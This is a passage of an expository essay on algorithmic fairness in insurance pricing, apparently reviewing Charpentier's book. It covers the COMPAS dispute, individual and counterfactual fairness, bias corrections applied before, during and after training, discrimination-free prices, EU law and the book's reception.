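This conflict was behind a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported in 2016 that the tool was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but that it more often overrated the risk of Black defendants and underrated that of white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 42% of Black and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk, according to The Washington Post (2016). These false positive rates differ, so COMPAS fails equalized odds.

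Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same for both groups. Charpentier's book reports that among defendants the tool rated high risk, 35% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants did not reoffend. By that measure, the tool was slightly harsher on white defendants.

Both sides' figures were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates. Some critics of ProPublica wanted a higher cutoff for "high risk", but the error rates were still unequal at that cutoff.

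Which complaint matters more is a moral question, and the answer may differ between courts and insurers. A defendant who does not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a harsher sentence, which is a good reason to care about false positives. That reason may be weaker in insurance, because a driver who pays a high premium and has no accident was still covered all year. So the COMPAS case is good evidence that the criteria conflict, but it doesn't show that insurers should adopt ProPublica's criterion. The data are also imperfect, because the studies count arrests rather than crimes, much as insurers record claims rather than accidents.

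### Similar people, similar prices

An insurer can satisfy a group criterion and still charge two nearly identical people very different prices. Individual fairness, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar people to get similar predictions. Charpentier writes this as

d_y(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ≤ d_x(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of people i and j.

The gap between two people's predictions, as d_y measures it, may not exceed the gap between their permitted characteristics, as d_x measures it.

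The distance d_x is hard to choose because someone has to decide whether a ten-year age gap makes two drivers more different than a different address does. A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, adjusts for the different scales of the variables, but it doesn't determine which differences should matter. If d_x gives a lot of weight to address, two otherwise identical drivers from different parts of a segregated city no longer count as similar. Individual fairness also permits large gaps between groups. The book's first simulated example has such a gap, even though people with the same record always get the same score.

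In *A Multi-Criteria Fair Gaussian Regressor for Insurance Premium*, Jamotton and Hainaut (2026) build a pricing model that enforces both individual fairness and demographic parity, and examine how much this reduces actuarial fairness.

### The same person in the other group

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with himself or herself. The prediction should be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to the other group:

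P[Ŷ(S←0) = y | X = x] = P[Ŷ(S←1) = y | X = x],

where S←1 means that we set the person's group to 1. Nobody can observe both versions of a person, so the comparison needs assumptions about what causes what.

We can imagine changing a policyholder's sex in two ways. Suppose a woman drives 12,000 km a year, more than 70% of the women in the portfolio. We could change only her sex, which gives a man who drives 12,000 km. An insurer that ignores sex always passes this test, because its model's inputs stay the same. Or we could change her sex and whatever depends on it. If men drive more, the man who drives more than 70% of men might cover 16,000 km. The test then compares her premium with his, and an insurer that charges by mileage may fail. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024), which Charpentier co-wrote, calls the two approaches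 *ceteris paribus* (other things equal) and *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes).

The second approach matches people by quantile. It replaces a woman's mileage x with F₁⁻¹(F₀(x)), where F₀(x) is the share of women who drive at most x and F₁⁻¹ gives the mileage at the same position among men. When there are several variables, Charpentier and his co-authors follow a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and match one variable at a time. Each step keeps people in the same order, so it is fairly easy to explain to a customer.

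If every woman pays the same as the man at her quantile, the whole distribution of premiums is the same for women and men. This version of counterfactual fairness therefore implies strong demographic parity, and conflicts with calibration whenever claim rates differ between women and men. Researchers disagree about how closely counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are related. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) cites one paper called "Counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity" and another whose title begins "Counterfactual fairness is not demographic parity".

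Quantile matching also needs strong causal assumptions. It assumes that women and men drive different distances because of their sex, not because a hidden factor affects both sex and mileage. This is easier to accept for sex, which comes before any driving, than for religion or place of residence. It also assumes that a woman would keep her mileage rank if her sex were changed, which no data can confirm. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) defends the approach by arguing that its main condition holds in almost all fairness problems, but acknowledges that the stricter assumptions behind its theoretical guarantees describe an ideal setting. In the book's first simulated example, a hidden factor affects both x and group membership, so the first assumption fails. Changing a person's group would not change x, but quantile matching would.

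Some critics doubt that the question makes sense. Fahrenwaldt, Furrer and colleagues (2024) discuss constructivist theories in *Fairness*, their report on a Copenhagen workshop about insurance. These theories hold that race and gender are social categories which, because of historical inequalities, influence nearly everything in a person's life. If so, almost every variable has to change along with S, and it is hard to say in what sense the result is still the same person. But Fahrenwaldt and colleagues also see a use for causal models. An insurer that wants to excuse a gap between groups can usually find some correlated variable to explain it, and a trustworthy causal model would limit which variables the insurer could use.

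*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) calls counterfactual tests underexplored in the insurance industry. It proposes estimating how much each customer's premium would change if they belonged to a different group, then taking the median change. The median can be zero even when some customers would see large increases and others large reductions, so the paper also looks at the full distribution.

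### Tolerances and sampling error

Real data almost never give exactly equal rates, so anyone applying these criteria has to decide how much inequality to tolerate. Charpentier describes the four-fifths rule, under which the lower of two groups' selection rates should be at least 80% of the higher. A California commission issued it in 1972 in its guidelines on hiring, and US federal agencies adopted it in 1978. In the 24-person example, the rates are 25% and 75%, a ratio of one third.

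The rule suits hiring better than insurance, where claims are often rare. If a model flags 1% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio is 50% and the model fails. If we count the people it does not flag, the rates are 99% and 98%, and the same model passes easily. A limit on the absolute difference gives the same result either way, but it can make a doubled rate look negligible.

A large gap between groups may also be due to chance. In the 24-person example, ten people had no event, three in group 1 and seven in group 2. The model flagged four of the ten, all in group 2, so the false positive rates are 0% and 57%. If we picked three of the ten at random to stand for group 1, we would miss all four flagged people one time in six, so these rates are weak evidence of a real difference. As an alternative to fixed thresholds, Charpentier describes a 2018 proposal by Besse and colleagues to calculate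 a confidence interval for the fairness measure.

With small groups, an insurer can just as easily miss a real difference. Baumann and Loi propose testing sufficiency by comparing the actual claims of men and women who pay the same premium, but warn that finding no difference doesn't prove there is none. Suppose everyone pays €400 and has a 10% chance of a €4,000 accident. A comparison of the average claims of 500 men and 500 women then has a margin of error of about €150. If the insurer compares 50 members of a minority with 5,000 other customers, the margin is about €330, so the test would usually miss an overcharge of €200 a year for each member of the minority.

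## Correcting prices, and how other researchers have responded

Once an insurer has found what it considers an unfair gap between groups, it can correct the data, the model's training or the finished prices. Around the time of the book, Charpentier and colleagues wrote papers that apply all three options to motor insurance.

### Before training

Suppose that men drive 15,000 km a year on average and women 11,000 km. Besides deleting sex from its data, an insurer can subtract the part of each driver's mileage that sex predicts. A man who drives 17,000 km and a woman who drives 13,000 km then both count as driving 2,000 km more than expected, and the model treats them alike. Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*, write the adjustment as

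x⊥ = x − α · s(sᵀs)⁻¹sᵀx.

Here x lists one variable, such as mileage, for all policyholders, and s lists their sex as a number. If we measure both from their averages, the expression after α is the ordinary regression prediction of mileage from sex. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that prediction to remove. The method removes only linear relationships. If men's mileage varies more than women's, an extreme figure is still evidence that the policyholder is a man, even after the averages match.

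Reweighting changes how much each record counts without changing the record itself. If 10 out of 100 men and 5 out of 100 women made a claim, the overall claim rate is 7.5%. The insurer can count each man's claim as 0.75 of a claim and each woman's as 1.5, then adjust the weights of the drivers without claims so that each group still counts as 100 people. Men and women then have the same claim rate in the weighted data, though the rates may still differ between men and women who drive a particular car.

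### During training

An ordinary pricing model chooses its parameters to make its prediction error as small as possible. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, describe a general way to add fairness to this goal. The model minimises

L(h(X), Y) + λ · p(h(X), S),

where L measures how far the prices h(X) are from the actual losses Y, and p measures how strongly the prices depend on the sensitive attribute S. A larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy to reduce that dependence.

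A small invented portfolio shows the effect. Half the customers belong to group A and half to group B, and the two types of car they drive are equally common.

| | Car a | Car b |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, group A | €100 | €200 |
| Expected loss, group B | €200 | €300 |
| Group A's share of drivers | 80% | 20% |

A model that ignores the group charges €120 for car a and €280 for car b, so group A pays €152 on average and group B €248. Now choose the prices that minimize L + λp, where L is the average squared error and p is the squared difference between the two groups' average prices. With λ = 1, the prices are about €167 and €233, and the group averages become €180 and €220. As λ grows, both prices approach €200.

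Equal averages give only weak demographic parity, so Grari and colleagues use a stricter test. They train a second model, called an adversary, to predict the customer's group from the price alone. The two models train in turns, and the pricing model scores better when the adversary predicts badly. If even the best adversary can't beat a guess based on the sizes of the groups, the price contains no information about the group.

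When the sensitive attribute is a number, such as age, this simple adversary can miss a link between it and the price. If the youngest and oldest drivers both pay high prices, the average age may be the same at every price, and an adversary that predicts average age will find no pattern. Grari and colleagues therefore also use the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of the price can have with any function of age. It is zero only if price and age are independent.

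The three authors, two of whom worked at the insurer AXA, warn that generic fairness algorithms can be counterproductive in insurance. Insurers often condense addresses and car models into risk scores before feeding them into the pricing model. Correcting for bias only in the pricing model may throw away useful information along with the bias. The authors' model learns the scores and the price together.

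### After training

The third option takes a finished model and adjusts its prices. In *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Charpentier and his co-authors replace the groups' separate price distributions with a single average distribution. For a customer with characteristics x in group s, the new price is

m*(x, s) = Σₛ′ pₛ′ · Fₛ′⁻¹(Fₛ(m(x, s))).

This applies quantile matching to prices instead of mileage. The insurer looks up the price at the customer's rank in every group, then averages those prices, weighting each by the group's share of all customers, pₛ′.

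Suppose one group of customers pays prices of €100, €200 and €300, and another group of equal size pays €200, €300 and €400. The lowest prices average €150, the middle ones €250 and the highest €350. Charging both groups these averages satisfies strong demographic parity. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and the insurer still collects €250 per customer on average.

But two customers with the same expected loss can now pay very different prices. If both originally paid €200, the one in the middle of the first group now pays €250, and the one at the bottom of the second group now pays €150.

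The paper applies the method to the French motor data described earlier, using 7,973 men and 4,464 women whose policies ran for nearly a full year. To bring both sexes to the overall claim rate of 8.67%, the simplest correction would multiply every woman's predicted probability by 1.058 and reduce every man's by 3%. (The paper's results table prints factors of 1.11 and 0.94 instead, which don't follow from these claim rates.) Averaging the distributions gives corrections that vary with the size of the prediction and with the model:

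| Model | Man, originally 10% | Woman, originally 10% | Man, originally 20% | Woman, originally 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.83% | 10.38% | 19.50% | 20.77% |
| Gradient boosting | 9.66% | 10.49% | 18.68% | 21.63% |
| Random forest | 8.92% | 12.80% | 18.26% | 21.12% |

Gradient boosting and random forests both combine many decision trees. The correction raises a woman's 10% prediction in all three models, by more than a quarter with the random forest but by less than a twentieth with logistic regression. When age is the sensitive attribute, even the direction of the correction differs between models. For a driver over 65 with an original prediction of 20%, the corrected figure is 19.8% with logistic regression, 23.8% with gradient boosting and 12.5% with the random forest. An insurer would find these differences hard to explain to a customer. The paper also doesn't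 report how much the correction reduces accuracy.

### Five corrections on one insurer's data

Moriah and colleagues did measure that cost, though for other methods. They used confidential data on an insurer's cover for broken car windows. When their model included sex, men's predicted premiums were 35% higher than women's on average. When the model left sex out, they were still 27% higher. They used this second model as the reference for five corrections.

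| Method | When | Dependence of premium on sex | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 29.0% | 164.2 |
| Delete variables linked to sex | Before | 18.3% | 170.6 |
| Subtract the part that sex predicts | Before | 27.7% | 163.0 |
| Add artificial policyholders | Before | 28.1% | 164.9 |
| Require similar errors for both sexes | During | 31.7% | 164.3 |
| Move premiums towards those of similar drivers of the other sex | After | 29.1% | 164.7 |

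The dependence figures estimate the maximal correlation between premiums and sex, so 0% would mean that the two are independent. The crudest method did best by this measure. Deleting four variables (the car's price, fuel and gearbox, and whether there was a second driver) cut the dependence by 37% and raised the prediction error by 3.9%.

The subtraction method had little correlation to remove, because no numerical variable had a linear correlation of more than 8% with sex. The 9,588 artificial policyholders balanced the numbers of men and women at each level of claims but left the links between sex and the other variables in place.

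The method that acts during training made the dependence worse. It required the model to be about equally accurate for men and women, but a model can meet that requirement while charging them very different premiums. The result is therefore weak evidence about the penalty that Grari and colleagues use, which targets the dependence directly.

The last method compares each driver with five similar drivers of the opposite sex. On a test set of 14,000 people, women's premiums initially totaled about €17,400 less than those of comparable men. The correction reduced this gap to about €600, so similar men and women paid similar prices. Premiums still depended on sex as strongly as before, because men and women in this portfolio often aren't similar. When the researchers applied the correction as strongly as possible, everyone got the same premium.

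### Removing proxies without equalising the groups

Some actuaries think that equal distributions are the wrong target. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, want to stop an insurer from inferring a customer's group, but accept differences between groups that remain after that. Their discrimination-free price is

h(x) = Σₛ μ(x, s) · P(S = s),

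where μ(x, s) is the expected loss of someone in group s with characteristics x, and P(S = s) is that group's share of the whole portfolio.

In the two-car portfolio, each group has a weight of one half, and h charges €150 for car a and €250 for car b. This €100 difference equals the difference in cost between the cars within each group. The model that ignored the group charged €160 more for car b, and €60 of that came from who drives it. With h, group A still pays €170 on average and group B €230, because more of group B drive car b.

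The insurer may not collect enough money this way. If group B's expected loss in car b were €400 instead of €300, the average loss would be €240 per customer, but h would bring in only €225. The insurer would have to raise all its prices or choose different weights.

Moriah and colleagues tried something similar, averaging their model's prices for men and women, but premiums still depended on sex about as much as before. They describe this as a failure to resolve the links between sex and the other variables. Lindholm and colleagues would not consider the remaining gap a failure if it comes from differences in the permitted variables.

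To show that avoiding proxy discrimination is a different goal from group fairness, Lindholm and colleagues invented a case with no proxy discrimination. A customer's expected claim equals X₁. A second permitted variable, X₂, affects only how much claims vary around that figure. The protected attribute D has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂, but adds no information about claims once the insurer knows both. The obvious price, X₁, fails the group fairness criteria of demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency.

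The price fails parity because X₁ is correlated with D. It fails sufficiency because, among customers who pay the same price, those with extreme values of D tend to have extreme values of X₂, so their claims vary more. Their expected claims are still the same whatever their D, so this second failure seems minor for an insurer that charges expected losses. If the insurer compared average claims at each price, as Baumann and Loi propose, it would find no difference across values of D. Lindholm and colleagues suggest looking for weaker versions of the criteria that don't involve the whole distribution.

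Lindholm and colleagues' objection to parity is more serious. Suppose X₁ and D are unrelated among a second insurer's customers. That insurer can charge X₁ and satisfy parity, while the first insurer can't, even though X₁ predicts claims equally well for both. The first insurer could satisfy parity by charging X₁ − X₂/9, which is independent of D in their example, so they are not quite right that it could charge only a flat price. However, customers would then pay more or less because of X₂, which has no effect on their expected claims.

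Defenders of parity can reply that the example assumes the claims data are a fair guide to what people should pay. Moriah and colleagues write that parity becomes crucial when the data reflect past unfair treatment. Where redlining helped make a neighbourhood riskier, h will still charge its residents in full for their higher losses. The disagreement is then about whether today's customers should pay for that history, which a formula for removing proxies can't settle.

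### Who has to know the customer's group

All these methods need data on the sensitive attribute at some stage, but only some need to know it for each new customer.

| Method | Group needed in training | Group needed for each quote |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the part that the group predicts | Yes | Yes |
| Reweight cases | Yes | No |
| Penalise dependence on the group | Yes | No |
| Average the groups' price distributions | Yes | Yes |
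| Discrimination-free price | Yes | No |

*Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* quotes two US Supreme Court justices. Harry Blackmun wrote in 1978 that "in order to treat some persons equally, we must treat them differently". John Roberts argued in 2007 that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race. A method that uses the customer's group when quoting a price follows Blackmun's view.

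European law on sex and insurance is closer to Roberts's view. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a July 2026 discussion paper, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) conclude that the EU ruling bars insurers from using sex as an input but doesn't require equal prices for men and women on average. The paper comes from the staff of France's financial supervisor and is not its official position. On this reading, an EU insurer would probably break the law if it used a customer's sex to average price distributions, even to make prices more equal. It could still use a penalty during training or a discrimination-free price, because neither requires knowing the customer's sex to quote a price.

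On proxies, Chhun and colleagues cite the European Commission's guidance. Under it, a car insurer may charge more for a larger engine because engine size is directly related to risk, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. The insurer may not base its prices on the driver's height, which is related to sex but not objectively to risk.

Insurers often lack data on attributes other than sex and age. Most of the banks and insurers at workshops the supervisor held in 2025 collected little beyond customers' sex, age and address, plus health data for some policies. EU data protection law forbids them, with narrow exceptions, to process data on ethnic origin or religion. The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, especially in high-risk systems, which include systems for pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance. The provision on sensitive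 data was under revision in July 2026.

In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) propose a way for an insurer to calculate discrimination-free prices without seeing anyone's group. A trusted third party holds the sensitive attribute with errors deliberately added. For instance, each person's recorded group might be correct with a probability of 80%. Nobody can be sure of one person's group, but the errors are predictable in a large portfolio. If 44% of the records show group B, the true share p satisfies 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.44, so p is 40%.

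The same kind of correction works for losses. The insurer sends its customers' permitted characteristics and claims to the third party, which fits a separate model for each group, corrects for the errors in the records, and averages the results into a price that can be calculated without knowing the customer's group. If the error rate is unknown, the third party can estimate it by checking how often the records are right for a type of customer whose group is certain. The method becomes unreliable when the records are only slightly more accurate than chance. It also assumes that someone has collected the attribute and that customers trust whoever holds it.

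In the simulation Zhang and colleagues use, women have higher costs than men and 80% of smokers are women. Smoking itself adds 100 to a person's expected cost, which is also the discrimination-free surcharge. By their formula, a model that leaves out sex would charge smokers aged 20 to 40 about 260 more than non-smokers of the same age, because smokers are probably women.

Chhun and colleagues offer more general advice on choosing a method. A company that runs several models on the same data may prefer to correct the data once, while one that bought a model it can't inspect may be able to adjust only the output. They warn that a strong correction for sex can make a model less fair across age groups, and they advise insurers to check fairness for every relevant group after each change. They consider demographic parity poorly suited to groups whose risks differ substantially, which is closer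 to Lindholm and colleagues' view.

### How others have received the book

Lindholm and colleagues posted their paper in September 2022, well before the book was published, so the dispute about group criteria is not a response to the book. Researchers have mostly cited the book as a general reference. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, call it "a comprehensive overview" of discrimination and bias in insurance for actuaries. They take a different approach, seeking prices that don't change when the distribution of a protected attribute shifts slightly.

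Zhang and colleagues cite the book in their opening paragraph to support the point that fair pricing has become a challenge for regulators and insurers. Moriah and colleagues refer readers to it for a survey of the field and the conflicts between fairness criteria, but Charpentier co-wrote their paper, so this is not an outside opinion. Chhun and colleagues cite two articles that Charpentier co-wrote, but not the book.

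These citations suggest that specialists find the book useful, but they are too brief to show what anyone thinks of its arguments. No independent signed review seems to have appeared.
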